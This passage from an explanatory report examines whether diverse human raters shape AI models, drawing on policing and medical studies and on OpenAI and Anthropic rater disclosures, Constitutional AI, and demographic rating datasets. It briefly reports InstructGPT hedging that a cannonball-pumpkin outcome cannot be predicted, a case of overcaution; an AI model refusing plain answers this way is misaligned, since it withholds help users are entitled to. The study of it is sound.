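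Hong (2017), in *Black in Blue*, used this unevenness to compare forces between 2000 and 2010. As a force's share of minority officers rose, minorities made up a smaller share of the people it stopped and searched. Hong found no strong evidence that this improvement faded as forces tired of reform. Most of the improvement came in the forces that had relied most on racial profiling. Those forces had the most room to improve and probably faced the most pressure to change in other ways after the Macpherson Report, so the new recruits may not account for all of it.

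Wilkins and Williams (2008), in *Black or blue*, compared the divisions of one police department and found more racial profiling in divisions with more Black officers. This surprised them, because they had expected the pressure to fit in to weaken any benefit from Black officers, not reverse it. *Blue First and Foremost* cites this as a case of officers conforming to the culture around them. Shjarback, Decker and colleagues (2017), in *Minority representation in policing and racial profiling*, studied more than 150 local agencies in Illinois and Missouri and found no relationship between the racial makeup of the police and racial disparities in stops. The racial makeup of the town was a better predictor.

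All three studies compare places, which can mislead badly when officers of different races work in different places. Suppose a city has a quiet district and a busy one, and Black officers make 30 percent fewer stops than white officers in each.

| | White officers | Black officers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per 100 shifts, quiet district | 20 | 14 |
| Stops per 100 shifts, busy district | 60 | 42 |
| Share of shifts in the busy district | 20% | 80% |
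| Stops per 100 shifts, whole city | 28 | 36.4 |

Across the city, Black officers seem to make 30 percent more stops, but only because most of them work in the busy district. A researcher who had only the citywide figures would conclude that hiring Black officers increases stops.

### Officers on the same beat

Ba, Knox and colleagues found in *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* (2021) that Black officers there tend to work in districts with 47 percent more violent crime per resident. They warn that common methods in earlier research can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

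After three years of public records requests, the researchers assembled data on 2.9 million shifts by nearly 7,000 officers from 2012 to 2015. They compared only officers working the same beat in the same month, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. Chicago officers take their days off on a rotation that the department sets the year before, which leaves them little room to choose easy or difficult days. So when a Black officer covers a beat on one Tuesday night and a white officer covers it on another, the two should face similar conditions on average. The records also include shifts on which an officer stopped nobody. Most police data omit these shifts, even though deciding not to stop someone is also a use of discretion.

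Over 100 shifts, Black officers made 15.16 fewer stops (29 percent of white officers' average), 1.93 fewer arrests (21 percent) and 0.10 fewer uses of force (32 percent) than white officers in the same conditions. The difference was largest when the civilians were Black. Relative to white officers' averages, Black officers stopped 39 percent fewer Black civilians and 17 percent fewer white civilians. Most of the difference came from Black officers paying less attention to minor offences. Women of every racial group used less force than men.

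Hoekstra and Sloan (2020), in *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force?*, studied more than two million emergency calls in two cities where dispatchers have no say in which officer goes, so the officer's race is effectively random. White officers used force 60 percent more often than Black officers, and in mostly Black neighbourhoods they were five times as likely to use a gun.

This evidence addresses the main weakness of studies that compare places, but it answers a narrower question. Ba, Knox and colleagues measured what happens when a commander sends one kind of officer rather than another. That effect includes the groups' differences in upbringing, experience and opinion, so it is not the effect of race alone. They also do not claim that hiring more Black officers would produce the same gaps, since future recruits may be different and a change in staff may alter the department's culture.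 In roughly 40 percent of patrol assignments, every officer came from the same group, so no comparison between groups was possible.

It is also unclear how far the officers were acting for their group. Gilad and Dahan (2021), in *Representative bureaucracy and impartial policing*, analysed more than two million vehicle stops by four US departments. Black officers reduced racial disparities but did not treat Black drivers better than other drivers. They searched less often than white officers and seemed less inclined to use their discretion at all. When the police search one group more than others, an officer who searches fewer people overall helps that group without favouring it. In Chicago, the larger drop for Black civilians suggests more selective behaviour, though it could also arise if minor offences account for a larger share of stops of Black residents.

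Officers' political party mattered as well as their race. Ba and colleagues (2023) matched Chicago officers to voter records and compared Democrats with Republicans working in the same conditions. Democrats made 14 percent fewer stops and 12 percent fewer arrests, and used force 24 percent less often. The gap in force was about as large as the one between Black and white officers. Party is much closer to a measure of values than race is, so this is some of the best evidence that officials' values affect what they do, even after the same training. But a quota for race or gender would not control the mix of parties, so two police forces with identical racial makeup could treat civilians very differently if one had far more Republicans.

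The Chicago records also don't show whether residents got the policing they wanted. Many would welcome fewer stops for minor offences, but some would prefer stricter enforcement, and the study included no survey of residents' views.

### Newborn deaths and a missing variable

A well-known medical study shows what can go wrong when researchers have a lot of data but no random assignment. In *Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Disparities in Birthing Mortality for Newborns* (2020), Brad Greenwood and colleagues examined 1.8 million hospital births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. Black newborns die far more often than white newborns in the United States, and the researchers reported that this gap was much smaller when the baby's doctor was Black. The result attracted wide attention as evidence that patients do better with doctors of their own race.

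George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the same data in *Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Newborn Mortality* (2024) and reproduced the original result. But the original analysis had left out very low birth weight (under 1,500 grams), one of the strongest predictors of a newborn's death, and Black babies with very low birth weights were more likely to have white doctors. When Borjas and VerBruggen accounted for very low birth weight, the apparent benefit of a Black doctor became much smaller, and in many versions of the analysis it was no longer statistically significant.

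Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 in every 1,000 very small babies die, and 1 in every 1,000 others, whoever treats them. If 4 percent of white doctors' Black patients are very small, about 5 in every 1,000 will die. If 2 percent of Black doctors' Black patients are very small, about 3 in every 1,000 will die. The death rate is 40 percent lower with Black doctors even though both groups give the same care.

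The reanalysis removes the reason to believe that a doctor's race has a large benefit. Its estimate can't be distinguished from zero, though it could still reflect a small benefit. Studying more births would not have corrected the original estimate, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias. The same error can arise with raters. If women in a rater pool mostly judged medical conversations while men judged political ones, a difference in their ratings might come entirely from the conversations.

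Other hospital research suggests that skill is also part of the explanation. Meier describes a study in which both men and women survived heart attacks more often when the emergency doctor was a woman. In another, male doctors who worked alongside women got better results for female patients, especially those with unusual symptoms, which women doctors were more likely to recognise. Those patients benefited from knowledge that doctors could share. Diverse raters might also notice mistakes that others miss, but that would make the model more accurate without giving it their groups' values.

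### What reviews of the literature say

Reviewers generally describe the research as favourable overall. Meier points to several reviews, including a 2021 meta-analysis by Fangda Ding, Jiahuan Lu and Norma Riccucci, that find positive relationships across many policy areas and identities. He says published studies with null or negative results are relatively rare.

He also gives reasons to suspect that this overstates the effect. Researchers are less likely to submit a study that found nothing, and because the theory now specifies where representation should work, most of them look there first. The 44-country study is informative partly because it reports a result for every country. Most of those results were null, even though the study looked at girls' mathematics, a subject that researchers had picked out as especially likely to show an effect.

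Bishu and Kennedy (2020), in *Trends and Gaps*, reviewed 96 articles and found that most were about race or sex in American schools or police forces. Few researchers had interviewed officials or studied people with several relevant identities. The literature therefore contains little about religion, age, class or political outlook, which a developer might also want its raters to reflect.

The public can also be dissatisfied even when a group benefits. Meier cites a 2005 study of English local governments in which residents had lower opinions of their council where its staff was more representative, even after the researchers accounted for the council's performance.

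### Which conditions the evidence supports

The evidence that discretion matters is fairly good. Effects are clearest where one person can act alone, as when a police officer decides whether to stop a pedestrian, and they faded in rape cases, where an arrest needs several people to agree. The Texas results on supervision mostly fit this pattern. But no researcher in these studies experimentally varied how much discretion officials had, so other differences between the settings could be responsible.

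The evidence that an identity must be salient to have an effect is weaker. Consistent with the theory, women officers affected reports of rape but had no consistent effect on violent crime in general. But researchers often decide whether an issue is salient after seeing the results, so when a study finds no effect, they can keep the theory by saying the issue didn't matter enough to the group. A fairer test would rank issues by salience in advance.

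Both the 1976 survey and the interviews with women officers in *Blue First and Foremost* show organisations putting pressure on their staff. One of the women credited her success to being "just one of the guys". That pressure has limits, since Chicago officers who went through the same training still differed by race, gender and party. The same article cites a study of critical mass in which having more Black officers was associated with fewer killings by police only once they made up at least 35 percent of a force. Other studies found effects at much lower shares, and nobody has established why the numbers differ.

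The evidence is weakest on values. Almost all of these studies relate officials' demographic traits to results for clients without measuring what the officials believe. That gap may not matter much in a school or a police force, because a girl who passes mathematics has benefited whether her teacher acted out of solidarity or was just good at the job. It matters more for raters, because the purpose of recruiting them by group is to capture the group's values.

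None of the studies tests the effect of combining several people's judgments. The rape cases come closest, because an arrest also depends on several people's decisions. In those cases, having more women on the force made no measurable difference to arrests.

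## Laboratory documents: who the raters are and how much they decide

Raters can represent a group only if a developer hires people from that group and lets them make some of the decisions. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of their raters, to whom they had given very different amounts of freedom. Since then, developers have disclosed much less and have given part of the raters' work to AI models.

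### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. In a screening test, candidates flagged texts that could provoke strong negative feelings and ranked answers to the same prompt, and the researchers checked how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

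OpenAI's researchers wanted a team that could spot offence against many kinds of people, but they wrote that "for legal reasons, we can't hire contractors based on demographic criteria". The question about cultural groups therefore asked what candidates knew about groups instead of which groups they belonged to, and a candidate could recognise an insult to Muslims, for example, without sharing any Muslim's values.

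Because of that legal obstacle, a company that hires contractors for a long project may not be free to recruit representative raters as academic researchers have. They have recruited study participants by ethnicity and gender, and Sana and colleagues drew their panel from people who had already given their ratings.

Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Half of the respondents were men, and three quarters were under 35. Southeast Asian was the ethnicity given by 53 percent, and white by 32 percent. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent (about four people), and Americans made up 17 percent (about three).

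OpenAI also decided how contractors should settle conflicts between goals. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks when evaluating the finished model. A contractor with a firm view about which goal mattered more had to set it aside at one stage or the other. Contractors could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

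At least one instruction seems to have shaped the model directly. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

The prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, gave contractors few chances to draw on their group's values. Among the prompts used to train the reward model, 1.1 percent asked for a moral judgment, 7.7 percent asked for an opinion and 6.9 percent involved sensitive content.

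On prompts like these, which contractors did the rating made little difference. The researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. But the researchers don't describe the groups as demographic, and if the split was random, each group would have had a similar mix of people. The small gap is evidence that the models learned more than individual quirks, but it doesn't show whether a pool of raters from different backgrounds would have made similar choices.

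Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences and the contractors', and also those of the customers who supplied the prompts. Those customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave their raters much more discretion. They did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". In the helpfulness task, a rater chatted with the model about anything they liked, saw two answers at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In the harmlessness task, the rater tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Because raters chose the subjects, they could raise religion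 or family life if those mattered to them, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

Most of the raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues kept the ones who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. They did not filter by agreement, which they had found to be a poor guide to quality. When raters reviewed each other's work, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between answers was harder. A developer that filtered by agreement would therefore tend to lose the people who raised contested questions.

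When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers', they agreed about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, reports 74 percent agreement between researchers and raters. Those researchers monitored agreement throughout, but the task was also different. A figure of 63 percent is to be expected if raters were using their own judgment, but hard choices or carelessness would also produce it.

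The crowdworkers' freedom had limits. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful and that the model should always be polite and friendly. Staff also talked daily over Slack with a smaller group of "select" workers and discussed difficult cases with them. For cases like the nervous speaker, Anthropic's written guidance was that helping someone in a difficult personal situation "might involve showing empathy and understanding", while a practical request called for a concise answer. A rater from a community that finds soothing talk condescending could still have picked the blunt answer, but the guidance encouraged raters to favor the empathetic one.

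The crowdworkers were also a poor match for the American public. Of the 115 general workers who answered a survey, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic, though nearly one in five Americans is Hispanic. Of the 28 select workers who answered, one was Black, one was Hispanic and none was over 54. Anthropic had tried recruiting workers in other countries but stopped because the quality seemed lower in spot checks. When a user asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model cited US law and US opinion. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because US-based crowdworkers had trained it in English, though the text the model first learned from may also have favored a US perspective.

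A group's share of the raters can also differ from its share of the data. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of Anthropic's data. In *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors provided around half. Suppose that 14 of those 56, or 25 percent, had come from one community, and that the 51 less active contractors had all contributed equally. The community would have supplied anywhere from about 14 percent of the data, if it included none of the top five, to about 59 percent, if it included all of them. A developer that wants a representative dataset therefore has to limit or weight each person's contribution, as well as choose the right people.

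### What each role requires

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. He thinks InstructGPT's contractors mainly extended the designers' judgment, while Anthropic's crowdworkers mainly supplied evidence. Evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a word offensive. A developer has to run the whole process differently depending on which role it wants raters to play.

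| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check quality | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters | A single winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | A single winner is usually enough |
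| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both kinds of agreement check | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a representative, how would you weigh these values? | Avoid both kinds of agreement check | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

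Coyne calls mixing extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Representatives get their standing from the public, so they must be independent of the designers. A developer takes that independence away when it screens raters for agreement, trains them on worked examples, or overrules them.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly selection can change the pool. Suppose the plain-speaking community supplies 25 of 100 applicants, and the developer tests each applicant on 100 comparisons. The other applicants agree with the researchers 80 percent of the time. The community's members agree at the same rate on 80 of the comparisons, but only 30 percent of the time on the 20 that depend on tone, so they average 70 matches instead of 80. If applicants need at least 75 matches to pass, about 14 percent of the community's applicants and 91 percent of the others would pass, because scores vary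 by chance. The community's share of the pool would fall from 25 percent to about 5.

The developer could restore the head count by testing more people from the community until 25 had passed. But some members of any community like soothing talk, and they would pass more easily than the rest. The pool would have the right demographic makeup but still lack the view that set the community apart. OpenAI's cutoffs were soft, and it considered other criteria, so its screening probably had a weaker effect than in this example.

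Neither company kept its raters strictly to one role. Coyne points out that OpenAI's question about cultural groups fits the evidence model better than the extension model, and that Anthropic's Slack discussions diluted the crowdworkers' judgments with the company's own. His two examples of the authority model are research methods, not accounts of how a company trained a chatbot. One is "jury learning", which lets a classifier's user choose which groups' judgments count and in what proportions.

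A developer can also mislead the public by claiming one role for its raters and using them in another. For example, it might announce that its raters represent society but keep only those who agree with its staff. The raters then seem responsible for the model's behaviour, although the developer has kept most of the control. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

He doesn't think every question needs representatives. He would leave matters of style mostly to the company, ask knowledgeable people about facts, consult the community about what is offensive, and give the public authority over politically contested topics. The nervous speaker is hard to place in this scheme. Bluntness looks like a matter of style, which the company would decide, but people who find soothing talk condescending would probably call it a matter of respect.

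### How much the rules leave open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much raters decide. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare pairs of answers against 21 principles, such as being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which answer fitted it better, or whether neither did. The pairs came from two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF.

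They then sorted the pairs into three kinds. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In a *conflict*, at least two principles favour different answers. In an *indifference*, no principle favours either. A conflict might arise when someone who feels tired and can't concentrate asks a chatbot for advice. A principle about referring people to experts favours telling them to see a doctor now, while a principle about reducing anxiety might favour telling them to relax and get some sleep, so the rater has to decide which principle matters more.

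The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or none applied. Raters have to use their own judgment when principles conflict or none applies, but they also used it when the principles agreed. In those pairs, they chose against the principles 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The principles come from a project that began after Anthropic's dataset was made, so the dataset's raters had never seen them, and some may have acted on a value that isn't on the list. The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When GPT-4o took the raters' place, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, because it had defined that consensus. Models from two other companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and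 DeepSeek-V3, went against it 9.3 and 15.6 percent of the time in Anthropic's data. Some of the apparent arbitrariness is therefore disagreement with GPT-4o.

This matters for representation because a rater who disagrees with the consensus out of conviction looks the same in the data as one who wasn't paying attention. Buyl and colleagues also treat all the raters of a dataset as one annotator, so their results can't show whether groups of raters used their discretion differently.

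For pairs where principles conflicted, the researchers recorded which principle each choice agreed with. They used these results to estimate a ranking of the principles, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The raters of Anthropic's data gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won every time. They gave little weight to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is unsurprising in data about harm.

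The researchers then compared the raters' ranking with the rankings of models trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of pairs of principles that each model put in the opposite order from the raters. An identical ranking would score zero, and an unrelated one about 50.

| Model | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5 | 16.1 |
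| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 43.9 | 48.2 |

The reward models copied the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. In all four comparisons, the language model's priorities moved slightly away from the raters' after training, by amounts small enough to be due to chance. A reward model could therefore reflect a group's priorities without the language model adopting them.

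These results call for caution because Buyl and colleagues asked the language models which of two answers was better, and did not examine the answers the models write themselves. The models were small, and Llama-3 went against the consensus about two thirds of the time in Anthropic's data, which is worse than guessing. It may have just been bad at comparing answers. RLHF trains a model to write answers, not to judge them, so the raters' priorities could have affected its writing without showing up in this test.

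### What developers have disclosed since 2022

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the published documents of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, including how developers chose and prepared their raters. The latest documents cover Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in May and August 2025. He found that developers say little about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

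For OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onward, Chalkidis found nothing further about how the company hired or prepared raters, or how much preference data they produced. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data work platforms, which manage the people who choose between answers, evaluate them and look for safety weaknesses. Chalkidis found no demographics or selection rules for these workers. Google wrote of its first Gemini models that it considers gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Outsiders therefore can't even check whether the raters of these models resemble the public.

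In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose, including about the human-made data they acquire and the instructions they give to data workers. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed many of the criteria and added new companies. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

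Harder work also gives developers a reason to hire a less representative pool. *WebGPT* reports that its contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree because the tasks were challenging. Hiring such people makes sense if the aim is to judge facts, but it excludes most of the public, and people with degrees may not share the values of others in their demographic group.

### When a model does the rating

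Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that keeps human judgments of helpfulness but replaces human judgments of harmlessness with a language model's. The model compares two answers using a written principle, and developers train on its choices. The list of principles is called the "constitution". When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, it presented this as a way to give a model explicit values instead of letting human feedback determine them implicitly.

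An advantage of written rules is that anyone can read and criticise them once they are published, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate choices between answers. Written rules can also protect people whom no rater represents. According to Chalkidis, Claude's constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

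But someone still has to decide what the rules mean and which one takes priority when they conflict. Coyne argues that designers extend their own judgment when they choose the principles, while the model applies them using what it learned from its original training text. If a principle forbids cruelty, the model's idea of cruelty comes from how people used the word in that text, so a community that wrote little of the text has little influence on how the principle is applied.

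Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify how to rank their objectives when these conflict. In notes on its constitution, which Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explained that the model draws one principle each time it compares answers. If six of ten principles favour the warm answer to the nervous speaker, four favour the blunt one, and each is equally likely to be drawn, the warm answer wins about 60 percent of the comparisons. The people who draft the list therefore determine how often each answer wins, even if they don't intend to.

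A model that rates answers also ranks some principles above others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each put more than a third of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from Anthropic's human raters. The two models' rankings were closer to each other than to the raters', and both put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. A developer that relies on one such model is in effect using a single rater, even though many people would welcome those priorities.

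Raters had discretion in 2022, and those at Anthropic had a good deal of it. But they often had it because the instructions were vague, not because anyone had asked them to speak for a community. At OpenAI, the prompts seldom raised questions on which the values of a rater's community would matter. Too little has been published about current models to tell how much discretion their raters have.

Anthropic's first use of AI feedback also took judgments about harm away from human raters, and groups' values probably matter more in those judgments than in most requests for help. The remaining raters, however representative, can't influence a decision that a model makes from written rules. To influence it, a group would have to help write the rules and decide which take priority, as when developers ask a sample of the public to draft them.

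## Rating studies: how far demographic groups judge AI answers differently

Recruiting raters from different groups can change a model only if those groups would judge its answers differently. In studies where many people rate the same conversations, images or answers, the gaps between groups are usually small compared with the disagreement within each group, but they are large on a few subjects.

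### Separating a group from its members

When one Black rater and one white rater disagree about an answer, the cause could be race or anything else that differs between them. To tell whether race is the cause, researchers need many raters from each group. They also need many items, because the groups may differ on one item but not on others. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, had 170 people evaluate one hateful post and one neutral post. Raters' age and personality were related to their judgments, but two posts are too few to show that this holds for other posts.

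With many raters and many items, researchers can fit a regression of this form:

rating = baseline + group gap + rater effect + item effect + error

The item effect accounts for nearly everyone finding some answers worse than others. The rater effect is how strict one person is compared with the rest of their group. The group gap is the average difference that remains between groups, and the error term covers everything else, including carelessness.

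Leaving out the rater effects makes weak evidence look strong. If 23 people from a group each judge 350 conversations, the 8,050 ratings still come from only 23 people, and one very strict person can shift the group's average. The equation also uses the same gap for every item. A group that is stricter than others about jokes on religion and more relaxed about swearing could have an average gap of zero, so researchers have to let the gap vary by subject to detect these differences.

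A common measure of overall agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much two raters of the same item differ on average. Expected disagreement is how much two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset differ on average. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose a third of the ratings in a dataset are "unsafe" and the rest are "safe". Two ratings picked at random will differ about 44 percent of the time. If two raters of the same conversation differ 33 percent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.44, or 0.25. A low alpha doesn't show that people disagree along group lines, since every rater could have different tastes.

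### How much two groups overlap

Suppose two groups of equal size rate an answer, and each group's ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the two averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), psychologists conventionally call the gap small.

Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. The person from the higher group gives a rating 0.2 higher on average. Both people's ratings vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that the person from the higher group gives the higher rating is Φ(0.2/1.41), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is 56 percent, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical.

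Group membership explains even less of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1², or 0.01. The variance within groups is 1, so group membership explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1 percent, of the total.

The same gap is much clearer in averages, because individual differences mostly cancel out. If a researcher averages 100 raters from each group, the group that tends to rate higher comes out ahead 92 percent of the time. A demographic label can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating and still matter when comparing large groups.

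### Judgments of safety and harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected judgments of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For one part of the dataset, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. For the other part, 173 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

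The researchers removed 19 of the 123 Americans for low-quality work, including 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. Those numbers are too small to show a pattern. But disagreeing with other raters unusually often was one of the signs that prompted a closer look, so this check posed the same risk to minority views as OpenAI's screening test.

In-house safety experts had also rated the 350 conversations. They disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34 percent of the conversations, nearly always because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Replacing a company's staff with members of the public may therefore affect the labels more than changing which members of the public do the rating.

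*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts with a regression that included rater and conversation effects. It opens with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters. Race accounts for about 11 percent of the variance among those 48 raters, roughly ten times the share in the example above. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical.

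Across all 1,340 conversations, ratings did not clearly vary by ethnicity alone or gender alone, but they did for some combinations of the two. South Asian women were more likely than white men or women to give a rating other than "safe", while East Asian women had 53.5 percent lower odds than white men of calling a conversation unsafe. The article also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and graph caption give opposite directions for the effect. *GRASP* (2023) tested whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. It found no such pattern for age or gender alone in the 350 conversations, though gender mattered in combination with race.

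In this analysis, rater and conversation effects alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised the total only to 60 percent, because the rater effects already included differences between groups. Within that total, demographics and phase together accounted for 28 percent, and letting race interact with the other factors increased this to 30 percent. Most of this share may have little to do with demographics, because Homan and colleagues found that phase made the largest difference to ratings. The last phase used new conversations and only American raters.

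*Whose View of Safety?* avoided this problem by collecting all its ratings in one effort, recruiting equally from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. After quality checks, 637 people had given about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Alpha was 0.24, partly because the study favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

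They also calculated how often a random member of one group would find an image more harmful than a random member of another would. The last two columns below give their results in the terms of the worked example, again assuming bell curves.

| Who gives the higher harm rating | Probability | Equivalent gap (standard deviations) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rater over white rater | 57% | 0.25 | 1.5% |
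| Woman over man | 55% | 0.18 | 0.8% |
| Gen Z rater over Gen X rater | 50.3% | 0.01 | under 0.01% |

These figures measure how harmful the raters themselves found an image. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find it, the probability fell from 57 to 53 percent for race and from 55 to 52 percent for gender. A developer that asks raters what most people would think, as in Coyne's evidence role, may therefore get smaller differences between groups than one that asks raters for their own reactions.

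The researchers argue that members of narrower groups, such as young Black raters, have more in common than members of broad ones. Their evidence is a ratio that exceeds 1 when members agree with each other more than with outsiders. It was about 1.4 for Black members of Gen Z and 1.04 for Gen Z as a whole. This evidence is good for young Black raters but weak for most other groups. The researchers tested 41 groups and pairings, and only three results remained statistically significant after correction for that many tests: Black raters overall, Black millennials and Black members of Gen Z.

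### Preferences between models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected preferences between answers, rather than judgments of harm, from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a topic that people around them disagree about. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

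The models' rankings depended on which participants were sampled. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa.

Chance could explain part of this. Random panels of 100 people varied so much that no model in the top ten reliably won, and results from a regional sample vary by chance in the same way. Groups also raised different topics. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about travel and elections. Some models did well on controversies and badly on everyday requests, so a model could rank lower in a region because of what people there asked. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three kinds of conversation, which removes only part of this problem.

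They then simulated what happens when a panel chooses a model for everyone else. Each panel picked the model its own members rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well the whole population, or one group within it, had rated that model. In the US data, small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Panels of 100 men served the population worse than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels by the population's average rating, but they left non-white people worse off, which the overall average didn't show.

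Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others, so no panel could have pleased everyone.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes a newer and much larger British and American project called HUMAINE. Participants sent each message to two unnamed models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie on several qualities. A statistical model estimated the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, to avoid attributing young people's preferences to, for example, Democrats, who might be younger on average.

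Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with older people and was first overall.

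Ranks exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-placed models had scores too close to tell apart, so a slight change in taste could move one several places. Participants also chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the age gap may partly reflect what people of different ages asked about. The study comes from employees of Prolific, which supplies research participants and has a commercial interest in showing that it matters who they are.

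### Studies that found no difference

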